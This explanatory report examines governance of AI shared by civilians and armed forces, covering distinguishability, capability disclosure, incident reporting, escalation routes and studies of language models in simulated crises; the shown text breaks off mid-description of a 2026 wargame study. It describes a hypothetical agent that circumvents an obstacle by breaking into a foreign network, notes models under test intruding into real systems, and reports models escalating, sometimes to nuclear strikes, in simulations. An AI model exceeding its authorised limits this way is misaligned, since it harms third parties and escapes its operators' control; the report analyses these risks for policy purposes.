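# Governing AI shared by civilian and military users: capability disclosure, incident reporting and the risk of escalation

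## Why AI shared by civilians and armed forces raises a risk of escalation

Businesses, the public and armed forces now use many of the same artificial intelligence (AI) models, which run on the same kinds of chips and often come from the same companies. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software so that the bank can fix them can also find flaws in a power grid's software for a military hacker to exploit. A government therefore struggles to tell what a rival's AI is for. It also struggles to tell whether damage caused by an AI system was intentional. If it guesses wrong about either, it may respond to a threat that never existed.

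Policy writers most often propose two remedies. The first is disclosure, in which companies tell governments, and governments tell each other, what powerful AI systems can do. The second is incident reporting, in which someone gives notice when an AI system has caused harm or acted outside the limits its operators set.

### The AI stack

The "AI stack" is the set of layers an AI system depends on. Chips and data centres are at the bottom. Training and running a large model takes thousands of specialised processors, housed in data centres with enough power, cooling and networking to run them together. Few organisations own such data centres, so most rent computing time from a cloud company.

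Developers next need data, such as text, images, computer code or sensor records, and people to clean and label it. They use the data to train a model, which means adjusting billions of internal numbers until the outputs become useful. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many tasks. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini run on foundation models.

Ordinary software surrounds the model, including standing instructions, filters that block some requests, and connections to databases or other programs that let the model take actions as well as produce text. The top layer is deployment, which covers who gets access, on which network and for what job.

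Other lists divide the stack differently. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), an executive order on selling whole stacks abroad, treats security measures as a separate layer and lists applications last. Its five example applications are all civilian, including healthcare and agriculture, but it requires the Secretary of Commerce to consult the Secretary of Defense when choosing which export packages to support.

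Civilians and armed forces can share some layers of an AI system and not others. An army might run its own model in rented commercial data centres, or install a commercial model on a closed network with military data.

### Dual-use technology and shared suppliers

In arms control, "dual-use technology" usually means technology with both civilian and military uses. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) traces the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which in the 1990s applied it to technologies that underlay weapons of mass destruction but also had peaceful uses. Some writers now apply it more broadly, to anything with a good purpose and a possible harmful one.

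Some US policy texts instead reserve the term "dual-use" for capabilities that threaten public safety or national security. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, used "dual-use foundation model" in roughly that way. A model that handles army payroll is dual-use in the arms-control sense but probably not in the narrower US sense, so readers have to check which meaning applies in a given rule.

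Many ordinary goods are dual-use. Boulanin and colleagues note that Toyota pick-up trucks became ISIS's favoured vehicle. They think AI differs partly because it lets people carry out sophisticated operations, such as cyberattacks, for which they would otherwise lack the skill or money. Military use of AI is also harder to see, because a model with new instructions runs on the same machines as before, whereas a truck with a machine gun bolted to the back looks different from a farmer's truck.

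Civilians and the armed forces in the United States have quickly come to share AI suppliers. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the defence department had taken on Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for national security work. On 1 May 2026, the department announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its classified networks, according to *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists the chipmaker NVIDIA and the cloud provider Amazon Web Services as well as model developers, so the shared suppliers provide hardware and computing as well as models. By September, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million staff were using its own AI platform, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access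 to ChatGPT* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

China has reached a similar position in a different way. Its government encourages the armed forces and state-owned arms makers to work with civilian firms, under a policy called "military-civil fusion". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. It found 1,560 winning organisations, only 338 of which won more than one contract. An outside observer trying to list China's military AI suppliers would have to track more than a thousand organisations that appear only once in the notices.

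### How conflicts escalate

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as crossing a line. An extra shell fired in a long bombardment hardly counts. The two sides may disagree about where the line is, because it exists only in people's minds. Writers on strategy distinguish three routes to escalation.

Escalation is deliberate when a government knowingly crosses a line. In the First World War, Germany lifted its restrictions on submarine attacks against shipping, hoping to strangle the British war economy. It accepted the risk of drawing in the United States, which then entered the war sooner than Germany had expected.

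Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side acts deliberately but does not realise that it is crossing a threshold that matters to the other. In late 1950, United Nations forces drove north through Korea after expelling the invaders from the South. Officials in Washington considered whether China might intervene and dismissed the possibility. Chinese leaders had tried to signal that they would enter the war and did not realise that the signal had failed. Their army attacked, and the fighting continued for more than two years.

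Accidental escalation begins with an unintended act. On 24 August 1940, a small group of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force deliberately bombed Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz, the long bombing campaign against British cities.

Each route to escalation calls for a different response. A threat of retaliation may stop a government that is considering a deliberate step, but it will not stop one that does not know it is about to escalate. That government needs information. Accidents call for careful engineering and procedures beforehand, and for an explanation that the other side can believe afterwards. These responses can also conflict, because a state that works hard to reassure its rival may look unwilling to fight and so invite deliberate escalation.

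How often wars start by mistake is disputed. An analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have broken out without leaders' authorisation. This is a good reason not to treat every malfunction as the start of a war, but mistakes can still escalate a war that has already begun. The events of 1940 and 1950 both took place during wars, and the mistakes helped determine how far the violence spread.

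### The security dilemma

States can also frighten one another without an accident. A country that fears attack may build up its forces only to protect itself. Its neighbour can see the forces but not the motive, so it arms too, as a precaution. The first country takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both have spent money and become less safe, though neither wanted a fight. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950.

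Robert Jervis, another political scientist, later argued that the trap is less severe when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. For AI, the corresponding property is distinguishability, which is how easily an outside state can tell civilian from military use of a technology. A related property is integration, which is how deeply a technology is built into both the civilian economy and the armed forces. When distinguishability is low and integration is high, a state can't easily tell whether a rival's new data centre serves a hospital system, a weapons programme or both.

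AI may make the dilemma worse. In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre argue that as military strength comes to depend more on software, leaders may find it harder to judge who is stronger, and may miscalculate as a result. But they add that AI might instead improve intelligence-gathering enough to make military power easier to assess. Garcia, in *AI in military decision-making*, is less hopeful, arguing that states guard their AI capabilities so closely that others cannot assess their intentions, which encourages them to assume the worst.

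Horowitz and Scharre also describe how a military that thinks its rival is about to field a new system may cut its own tests short to keep up. This can happen even if neither side is actually racing. They worried about a "race to the bottom" on safety rather than a classic arms race, and in 2021 they still judged military spending on AI to be fairly modest. If they are right, the same mistrust that makes accidents more frequent also makes each side less willing to accept that an accident was unintentional.

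### Capability reports and incident reports

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), a paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gives the example of a drone that accidentally strays into a neighbouring country's airspace at a tense moment. The neighbour does not know what the drone can do or whether its owner uses it for mapping, spying or attack. It also does not know why the drone crossed the border or whether anyone ordered it to.

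Disclosure addresses uncertainty about what AI systems can do and what they are for, ideally long before any drone is launched. Its basic tool is the capability report, a notice to a government that a model can do something with serious security consequences, whether or not harm has occurred. Incident reporting addresses uncertainty about what has happened. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorised limits, and a near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not.

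| | Capability report | Incident report |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts it | Evidence, often from a test, that a model has a dangerous ability | Harm, or a breach of authorised limits |
| What the recipient wants to know | What can this system do? | What just happened, and did anyone intend it? |
| Time available | Usually some, since the model may not be in use yet | Perhaps very little, if the recipient is already choosing a response |
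| What the sender risks | Exposing a secret or helping someone misuse the model | Admitting a fault or a weakness |

Capability disclosures and incident reports cannot replace each other. Even a full and honest account of a model's abilities does not show who was using it at a particular time. An incident report can explain one failure, but a rival may still have to guess what else the system can do. Some events call for both documents, such as when a system breaks out of its limits using a skill its developers did not know it had.

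Tests can show what an AI system can do, but its purpose depends on its owner's plans, and a rival mostly has to take the owner's word for those. According to an article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, stability depends on being able to tell offence from defence, accident from intent, and malicious from civilian use. The article adds that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing. AI software leaves inspectors less to examine than a missile silo does.

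### Confidence-building measures

A confidence-building measure is a step, often voluntary, that states take to reduce mistrust and misreading, such as a notice of a military exercise, a visit by observers or a hotline. One state can take it alone, or several can agree on it. Puscas cites a UN expert group on outer space that divided such measures into those dealing with capabilities and those dealing with behaviour, which correspond closely to capability reports and incident reports. Puscas acknowledges that states may comply selectively, deceive each other or change course after an election. The measures also do not remove the causes of a conflict. They are still attractive because governments will sometimes accept a voluntary step when they would refuse a treaty.

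Proposals for confidence-building measures on military AI draw on Cold War precedents. The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea in 1972, and the Helsinki conference of 1975 led 35 states to exchange information about military activities, announce them and admit observers. Similar measures for outer space and cybersecurity followed in the 2010s. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed extending the approach to military AI, and the CNAS report of January 2021 examined possible measures and their drawbacks. UNIDIR began a project on the subject in 2022. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, applies the argument to nuclear risk and argues that psychology and organisational habits are likely to matter more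 than the technology itself. Diplomacy has moved more slowly. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, found that many international discussions in 2025 were still about terminology and concerns, although by 2026 there was talk of an AI incident channel between the United States and China.

Those conversations also tend to treat civilian and military AI separately. Boulanin and colleagues note that the talks behind the UN's Global Digital Compact largely left out the weaponisation of civilian AI because military matters were beyond their scope. The main forums on military AI looked only at military development, so neither fully covers a commercial model that a hospital and an air force both use.

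### What a designer has to settle

Anyone designing disclosure or incident reporting for shared AI, or judging somebody else's design, faces a run of questions in which the later ones depend on the earlier:

1. Can an outside state tell civilian AI from military AI at all, and at which layers of the stack?
2. By what routes could an accident or a misreading that involves shared AI grow into a conflict?
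3. Which dangerous capabilities should a developer report to its own government, and at what point?
4. How much can that government tell a rival without giving away military secrets?
5. What counts as an incident, and who has to report it?
6. Through what line, and by what procedure, should one government tell another of an AI incident?
7. Would the government at the other end believe the warning, and could it act in time?
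8. How much of the danger would remain even if all of this worked?

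## Finding out whether civilian and military AI can be told apart

For more than a century, governments have tried to limit weapons whose technology also has civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) asks why those efforts worked for some technologies and failed for others. It explains the difference in terms of distinguishability and integration, which can also help judge how much a state could learn about a rival's AI.

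### Detection and disclosure

Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by four signs: whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether makers develop them separately, whether owners deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. A battleship scores high on all four. Biotechnology scores low, partly because some microbes have both lethal and peaceful uses and are invisible to satellites. Integration depends on how many uses a technology has in the armed forces and the economy, and on how little it costs to add another.

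When a state can't tell a rival's permitted civilian activity from forbidden military activity, it needs better spying or inspectors on the ground. But if the technology is highly integrated across civilian industry and the military, inspectors see far more than the agreement covers. Someone who visits a civilian drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones may also learn how the firm designs its power systems and how many military drones the country could build in a war.

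States can usually tolerate one of these problems. When both are present, more inspection, the obvious solution to the first, makes the second worse, and few or no acceptable agreements remain. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

| | Easy to tell civilian from military | Hard to tell civilian from military |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range rockets after 1970: treaties with a mix of checks | Nuclear material: a treaty with intrusive inspections |
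| **Many uses** | Warships and aircraft: treaties that relied on spying or on limited inspections | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970: talks or proposals, but no agreements |

Nuclear technology shows why it matters how closely a technology is integrated with the rest of the armed forces. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside to find out which it is doing. Governments let them in because inspectors learn little there about tanks, aircraft or other military forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal their nuclear industry's secrets, but they raised no wider military objection.

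A technology can also move from one category to another. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles and wanted to inspect civilian launch sites as well as military ones, because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and pads. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the rockets and missiles were easier to tell apart, because the missiles were going into hardened underground silos while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed limits. Civilian and military spacecraft, by contrast, became harder to tell apart as they gained the ability to manoeuvre and dock, because a craft that could repair a satellite could also wreck one. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

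Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies, divided into 29 periods. They judged that 23 periods strongly support it, one moderately supports it and five neither support nor contradict it. That is a good record, but they were scoring their own theory. Only five periods fall in the dead zone, and for one of these, motor vehicles, the data list no attempt at a treaty, perhaps because nobody wanted one. The rocket history is more persuasive because the same rivals first failed and then succeeded in reaching an agreement on the same weapon. Other things changed in those years too, including the nuclear balance and the quality of spy satellites, but in 1971 American intelligence analysts concluded that rockets had become easier to tell apart because of differences between the rockets themselves.

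AI is not among the 24 technologies, because the data set includes only things that can serve as a weapon or carry one. But in their conclusion, Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will fall into the dead zone. Any sign of military purpose would be deep in the software, and states would refuse to open it to inspection because the same AI will be used in so many other military and commercial systems. They suggest watching behaviour instead of limiting capabilities, but concede that states could then respond only after the damage was done.

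The dead zone prediction concerns treaties that one side must be able to verify. A government that volunteers a notice about a capability or an accident can choose what to include, so the dead zone is a weaker argument against disclosure and incident reporting than against arms control. But the dead zone still limits how far the recipient can check the notice.

### Four points at which a rival could look

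In *The GPT Dilemma*, Alan Hickey (2024), who worked at OpenAI, applied these ideas to foundation models. "GPT" here stands for general-purpose technology, the economists' term for inventions such as electricity that spread through a whole economy. The dilemma is that foundation models make both civilian industry more productive and armed forces stronger, so a state that sees a rival adopt them has to guess whether the rival's aims are civilian or military.

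Earlier theorists asked whether a rival's forces were offensive or defensive. Hickey argues that for AI another question must be answered first, because nobody can sensibly call a stock of computer chips offensive or defensive before knowing whether it has a military use at all. How well an outsider can tell whether AI has a military use varies between four points in a system's development.

| Point | What a rival would examine | Distinguishability, as rated by Hickey |
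|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Data | Low |
| | Algorithms | Very low |
| | Computing power | Low to medium |
| Model capabilities | Generality, knowledge of particular fields, uncertainty about abilities | No fixed level; falls as any of these increases |
| System use | Hardware | High |
| | Software | Medium |
| | Information environment | Medium |
| Deployment | Specialisation | Rises as civilian and military models diverge |
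| | Spillover | Falls as civilian advances carry over to the armed forces |

**Inputs.** Computing power gets the best rating of the three inputs because it leaves physical traces. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and it has few customers. A data centre training a large model draws a lot of power and gives off heat that satellites might detect. These traces could show that a country is training a large model, but not for whom. Hickey expected weapons in the field to run on older chips, since soldiers need durability more than speed, but conceded that intelligence work and weapons research could use off-the-shelf chips.

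An outsider can learn little about a model's purpose from its initial training data, which are broad enough to serve any use. The smaller set used for fine-tuning, the later stage that adapts a model to a job, would be more revealing. Thousands of labelled pictures of missile launchers, for example, would strongly suggest a military use. But fine-tuning takes few resources, so someone can turn a civilian model into a military one with little outward sign. Algorithms are the least useful evidence, because companies guard the details closely and a finished model's weights, the numbers set by training, fit in files small enough to copy or move unseen.

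The better a model gets at general tasks, the less its abilities reveal about its purpose. Long-term planning helps both military commanders and retailers, and deep knowledge of a field such as biology can serve both legitimate research and dangerous projects. A model's abilities are also uncertain. Experts can estimate a missile's range, but people discover what a model can do mainly by testing it. Outsiders can test commercial models, as the evaluation company Vals AI did in November 2026, but armed forces generally test theirs in secret.

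**System use.** Hickey gives the only "high" rating here, to hardware. The paper's example is Aegis, an American system that shoots down short- and medium-range missiles. In 2009, Vladimir Putin welcomed a plan to deploy it because it would do little against Russia's long-range missiles, which supported Washington's claim that it was a defence against Iran. Software rates lower because its purpose depends on who uses it. For example, a firm's customer-service chatbot and an army's propaganda tool may share most of their code.

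The "information environment" is the material from which analysts draw conclusions. Foundation models make it easier to forge documents and images. The models also help analysts compare satellite pictures, radio signals and text, so a deceiver has to forge all of them consistently. Hickey leaves open which effect will be stronger.

Outsiders have a better chance of telling military models from civilian ones if armed forces use models built for narrow military jobs. A drone's model, for example, must navigate quickly while running on a small onboard computer, unlike an office assistant. Planning and weapons research impose fewer such limits, so civilian and military users may well choose the same model.

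The ratings are one author's untested judgement, and about half of them describe a direction instead of a level. Their order is still plausible. An outsider learns most where AI is used with specialised military equipment. But a good deal of military AI doesn't involve such equipment. It reads reports and sorts images on servers much like anyone else's.

### The conversion ratio

Hickey also proposes a ratio for how far civilian AI progress carries over into military strength. It divides the percentage improvement in military capabilities by the percentage improvement in civilian capabilities that produced it. If a 40% improvement in civilian models raises military capability by 10%, the ratio is 0.25, and if it raises military capability by 36%, the ratio is 0.9. On this account, a ratio near 1 indicates low distinguishability, because a country's civilian progress is then almost the same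 as military progress.

There is no common unit for x and y. A model might improve by 40% on programming tests and not at all at reading radar. A rival state also can't calculate the ratio, because armed forces keep their results secret and it can't observe y.

The ratio also doesn't show how large the military gain will be. At a ratio of 0.25, military capability still doubles if civilian capability rises by 400%, while at a ratio of 0.9, a civilian gain of 10% brings a military gain of only 9%. The ratio can also change as the technology improves. Suppose an air force will accept a target-recognition system only once it is right 99% of the time. Improving its accuracy from 90% to 98% would change nothing in the field, but going from 98% to 99% would change a lot.

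The ratio also doesn't account for time. Rivals have more room to respond when a military gain follows a civilian one after ten years than when it follows within a month. More fundamentally, spillover is different from distinguishability. Better engines help both airliners and fighters, yet Vaynman and Volpe rate civilian and military aircraft as easy to tell apart. A high ratio makes civilian AI more worrying to a rival, but whether the rival can tell civilian from military use depends on how the owner deploys the AI.

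In July 2024 Hickey judged the ratio low because armed forces had barely begun to adopt foundation models. The models were too unreliable for many military jobs, and testing them and retraining staff was expensive. AI companies also earned their money from civilians, unlike Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chipmaker that drew up to 95% of its revenue from the military or NASA.

### What American use in 2026 shows

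The claim that armed forces had barely adopted these models is out of date. Anthropic's model Claude became part of the Maven Smart System, a data platform that Palantir runs for the Pentagon. It sorted and analysed intelligence there, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news report that relays the BBC. US forces used Claude through Maven during the 2026 war with Iran. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported that a federal appeals court declined that April to interfere with how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

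Ordinary staff use commercial models too. GenAI.mil, the widely used Pentagon platform that Quiroz-Gutierrez described, offers ChatGPT, but no one can tell from its user count whether people are drafting emails or planning operations. Developers have also adjusted some models for military work. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported early deployments of "military-tuned frontier AI models" (frontier models are the most advanced of their day).

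All of this evidence measures adoption rather than military gain, so it cannot give a value for y. But it does remove the main reason for calling the ratio low. The ratio has very probably risen for intelligence analysis and office work. For weapons that must work on a battlefield without a connection to a data centre, the evidence is much weaker, and the 2024 judgement may still hold.

The same models became the subject of a public dispute over who decides how armed forces may use them. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the court's opinion, reports that Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told it in January 2026 to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and that on 24 February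 he gave Anthropic three days to accept. The company refused on 26 February.

The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a supplier's products and bar contractors from using them on defence work. President Trump had already told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026). On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

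There were really two designations under two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, and the courts have so far split over them:

- In California, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation on 27 August. She found it "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The Pentagon may still choose another supplier, but it may not use the label to punish the company for refusing its terms, as Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, explains.
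- In Washington, the federal appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority accepted the department's fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design to prevent it from performing national-security functions", as Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported.

Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the Washington case, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). On 20 November, Morse (2026) still treated the request as undecided in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* and thought the court would probably grant it. The Pentagon can exclude Claude for now.

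The department meant to finish replacing Claude by the end of August but missed that deadline, and had stopped using it by early October. 정 attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained the model. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the change had no operational impact, though Palantir has an obvious interest in saying so. If Sankar is even roughly right, a military can replace one company's commercial model with another's in a large system within months and keep the system working.

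This makes it hard for outsiders to monitor which AI models a military uses. A foreign intelligence service that had established which model Maven used in spring would have been wrong by autumn, and satellite images would not have revealed the change. It could have followed the case in the newspapers, because American companies can sue their government in open court. Few military suppliers in other countries will make such information public.

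### Military-civil fusion in China

China's leaders raised military-civil fusion to a national strategy in the mid-2010s. The policy draws civilian firms into defence work and is meant to pass the results of defence research on to civilian industry. For AI, this would mean deliberately integrating civilian and military work closely, so a foreign government might reasonably suspect any capable Chinese AI company of having a military customer.

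The contract notices that CSET studied give that suspicion some, but limited, support, because most of the winners appear only once. A single sale may be the start of a close relationship or a one-off software purchase. The notices also cover only what the military chose to publish, so they omit secret purchases, which are perhaps the most important ones. Counting contracts can show that technology moves between the civilian and military sectors, but not how much.

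Some China specialists think outsiders overstate the policy. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, 2021) argued that American officials often described an ambition as though it had already been achieved. Private firms still faced obstacles to defence work, and Beijing had adopted the policy partly because its civilian and military sectors were so poorly connected. The CSET figures, which are from later years, suggest that the connection has since improved, but they do not show that every Chinese AI firm works for the army.

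The distinction between civilian and military AI matters for escalation. If Washington treats all Chinese AI as military, it will see every new data centre in China as rearmament, and Chinese civilian firms will have no way to reassure it. A Chinese analyst who reads about GenAI.mil and Maven could make the same mistake about American companies, based on about as much evidence. US export controls have restricted sales to China of chips at or below 16 nanometres, the class needed to train frontier models. Hickey calls such restrictions a coarse tool because they hold back civilian and military users alike.

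### Ways to separate civilian from military AI

Proposals to separate civilian and military AI could be judged by whether the separation would be costly to fake and whether a rival could see it. Soviet missile silos helped arms control because they met both conditions. A separation that exists only in a contract or a server setting may protect privacy or security at home, but it won't do much to reassure a rival.

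Open weights complicate every proposal, because anyone can download a model whose weights have been released, run it on their own machines and retrain it. In 2024 Hickey could take some comfort that every company making frontier models was American and could set rules for its users. Chinese developers have since taken the lead in open-weight models, and neither the American nor the Chinese government can recall a model's weights once they have spread.

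**Usage policies** are the cheapest method. A developer's terms forbid certain uses, and its staff look for customers who break them. The Anthropic dispute shows that this method is fragile when the customer is a government, and that such a policy may not separate civilian from military use at all. Anthropic's two prohibitions covered particular practices, and Claude continued to analyse intelligence for the armed forces. The appeals court accepted the developer's power to restrain its model as a reason for excluding it, which gives other suppliers little encouragement to build in limits. When a model's weights are open, the developer has no account to close, and users can train away the model's refusals.

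**Government-only model versions** make the distinction clearer, since the developer offers one product to the public and another to officials. But outsiders can test only the public version, and because both versions usually come from the same base model, an improvement in one is likely to reach the other soon. This method therefore helps a company apply its own rules more than it helps a foreign government tell civilian and military AI apart. An armed force can also make its own version of an open-weight model without any company knowing.

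**Separate clouds** are the closest equivalent to the silo, provided the separation is physical. A guarded data centre on a military base is visible from orbit. A closed network inside a commercial data centre looks the same as the commercial systems around it, and a building that serves both kinds of customer may become a target in a war. American practice is mixed, since the May 2026 agreements put commercial technology on classified networks. Full physical separation would be expensive, and it would raise the disclosure problem again by showing an enemy exactly where the military's AI runs. Open weights make it easier for armed forces to leave shared clouds, because they can install a model on their own machines. But there is then no contract with a cloud company, which might have alerted an observer.

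**Military-only models** would separate civilian and military AI most completely. In *Mind the Gap*, Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker (2024) argue that it may be necessary to insulate military AI from commercial foundation models. They are concerned more with security than with reassuring rivals. Commercial models are trained on enormous collections of public material, including personal data that an adversary could exploit for surveillance and targeting. Someone could also plant misleading material in those collections to corrupt a military system later. Armed forces could avoid some of these risks by building their own models from data they control.

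They would also pay heavily for it, because frontier models are costly to train. The Pentagon's behaviour in 2026 suggests that it prefers the best commercial product to a purpose-built one. Outsiders could recognise a military-only model more easily if it were narrow, like a model for steering drones. A general military model would look to them like any other general model, and Hickey's related idea of restricting how general such models may be conflicts with how developers now build them. An army could save money by retraining an open-weight model and calling it military-only, but this would bring back the public training data that Khlaaf and colleagues wanted to keep out.

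**Limits on weapons platforms** restrict what states connect AI models to, such as missiles or armed drones, rather than the models themselves. Hickey thinks this is more workable than limiting the models because weapons platforms are the part outsiders can observe best. The precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors counted the missiles, read their serial numbers and watched crews destroy them. The treaty collapsed in 2019.

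An AI version would be harder to check. Inspectors can count launchers, but the owner could load different software the day after they leave. A workable rule would have to limit the hardware itself, for example by capping the number of a certain type of drone, whatever software it runs. Such a rule would also hold up better than the other methods when model weights are openly available, because anyone who downloads a model still has to obtain the weapon. Hickey suggests that states might in time inspect each other's models as well, perhaps starting among allies.

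Limits on weapons platforms would leave out most of the military AI that made news in 2026. Maven helps people decide what to strike, and the aircraft that carries out the strike may contain no foundation model. A country could keep every promise about its missiles and drones while relying more and more on commercial models to support their use.

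## Tracing how shared AI could turn an accident or a misreading into conflict

If outsiders often can't tell what a rival's AI is for, some will guess wrong. A wrong guess does little harm until a government acts on it. With shared AI, this could happen in four main ways, and in each, someone lacks an important fact when the decision is made.

### A civilian capability read as a military build-up

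Suppose a cloud company builds a very large data centre for its commercial customers. A rival state can see the building but not who will use it, or for what. Its planners must therefore guess, and most would rather overestimate a threat than miss one.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes this reasoning for AI weapons. Policymakers who cannot judge how much such weapons will matter may overestimate them for fear of investing too little, and their rivals then do the same. Commercial progress in AI can easily cause the same fear.

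The rival might respond by building more data centres of its own, or it might resort to sabotage. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) discusses a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under it, any state that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and the hope is that this would deter states from trying.

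For this to work, rivals have to be able to recognise a bid for dominance. If a rival sabotages a data centre that was serving ordinary businesses, it may believe it is enforcing a known rule, while the victim sees an unprovoked attack on its economy. That would be inadvertent escalation, caused by the rival not knowing the data centre's purpose. This route to conflict is slow, because data centres take months or years to build. Governments therefore have time to ask what a data centre is for, though they may not get an answer.

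### A commercial system that breaks in abroad

The second route can take a single night. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task on its own, running programs and using websites until it finishes. Suppose a company gives an agent a legitimate task but sets its limits carelessly. The agent meets an obstacle, gets around it through someone else's network, and ends up inside the systems of a foreign company or public service. In 2026, models under test did break into real companies' systems.

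The foreign defenders notice the intrusion and trace it. They may be able to establish which country the connection came from and which software made it. But they also need to know whether anyone in the other government ordered it, and they can't learn that from their own logs. An intrusion meant for spying may also look the same at first as one meant to do damage, so the defenders don't know how long they can safely wait.

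Shared suppliers make the evidence harder to interpret. If the rival's armed forces use the same commercial agent, its traces fit both a business accident and a military operation. The victim can't rule out a military operation just because the tool is commercial, since a government could choose a commercial agent as a disguise. If the victim retaliates for an intrusion that was really a mistake, it commits the first deliberate hostile act.

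### Faulty or hurried advice in a crisis

In a crisis, leaders receive many reports and have little time to read them, so they have good reason to let AI sort the reports and suggest responses. But suppose a model trained to recognise military vehicles in forests is used in a desert, where it labels a convoy of lorries as missile launchers. The officer who receives this assessment does not know that nobody had tested the model on desert images, and passes it on as fact to the commander, who orders a strike.

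Simmons-Edler and colleagues use the forest and the desert to illustrate that a model's performance can fall sharply in conditions unlike those it was trained in, and that its users may not notice. They also describe a border-patrol system that mistakes warning shots for an attack and recommends returning fire.

Keeping a human in charge of the final decision helps only in part, because a model can still influence which options reach that person. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). But *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) warns that officials may come to follow a model's advice with hardly any deliberation, which leaves the model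 in charge in practice.

The decision-maker does not know how far to trust this output in this situation. The other side sees the strike without knowing that it resulted from a mislabelled photograph.

### Simulated crises

Rivera and colleagues ran one of the first experiments on how language models behave in invented crises, using models that are now long out of date. In each run, the same model controlled eight imaginary countries, which interacted over 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from a diplomatic visit to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models in three opening situations (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times. They scored the actions from minus 2 for a step that eased tension to 60 for a nuclear action.

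All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant move towards calm over the 14 days. GPT-3.5's average escalation score in the neutral setting rose from about 10 to 26. Scores in some games also jumped in ways the researchers could not predict. In the neutral setting, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm chose nuclear action about 7% of the time. Starting the game with a cyberattack had no consistent effect. Average scores were higher than in the neutral setting for two of the four ordinary models and lower for the other two.

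*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and included accidents. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

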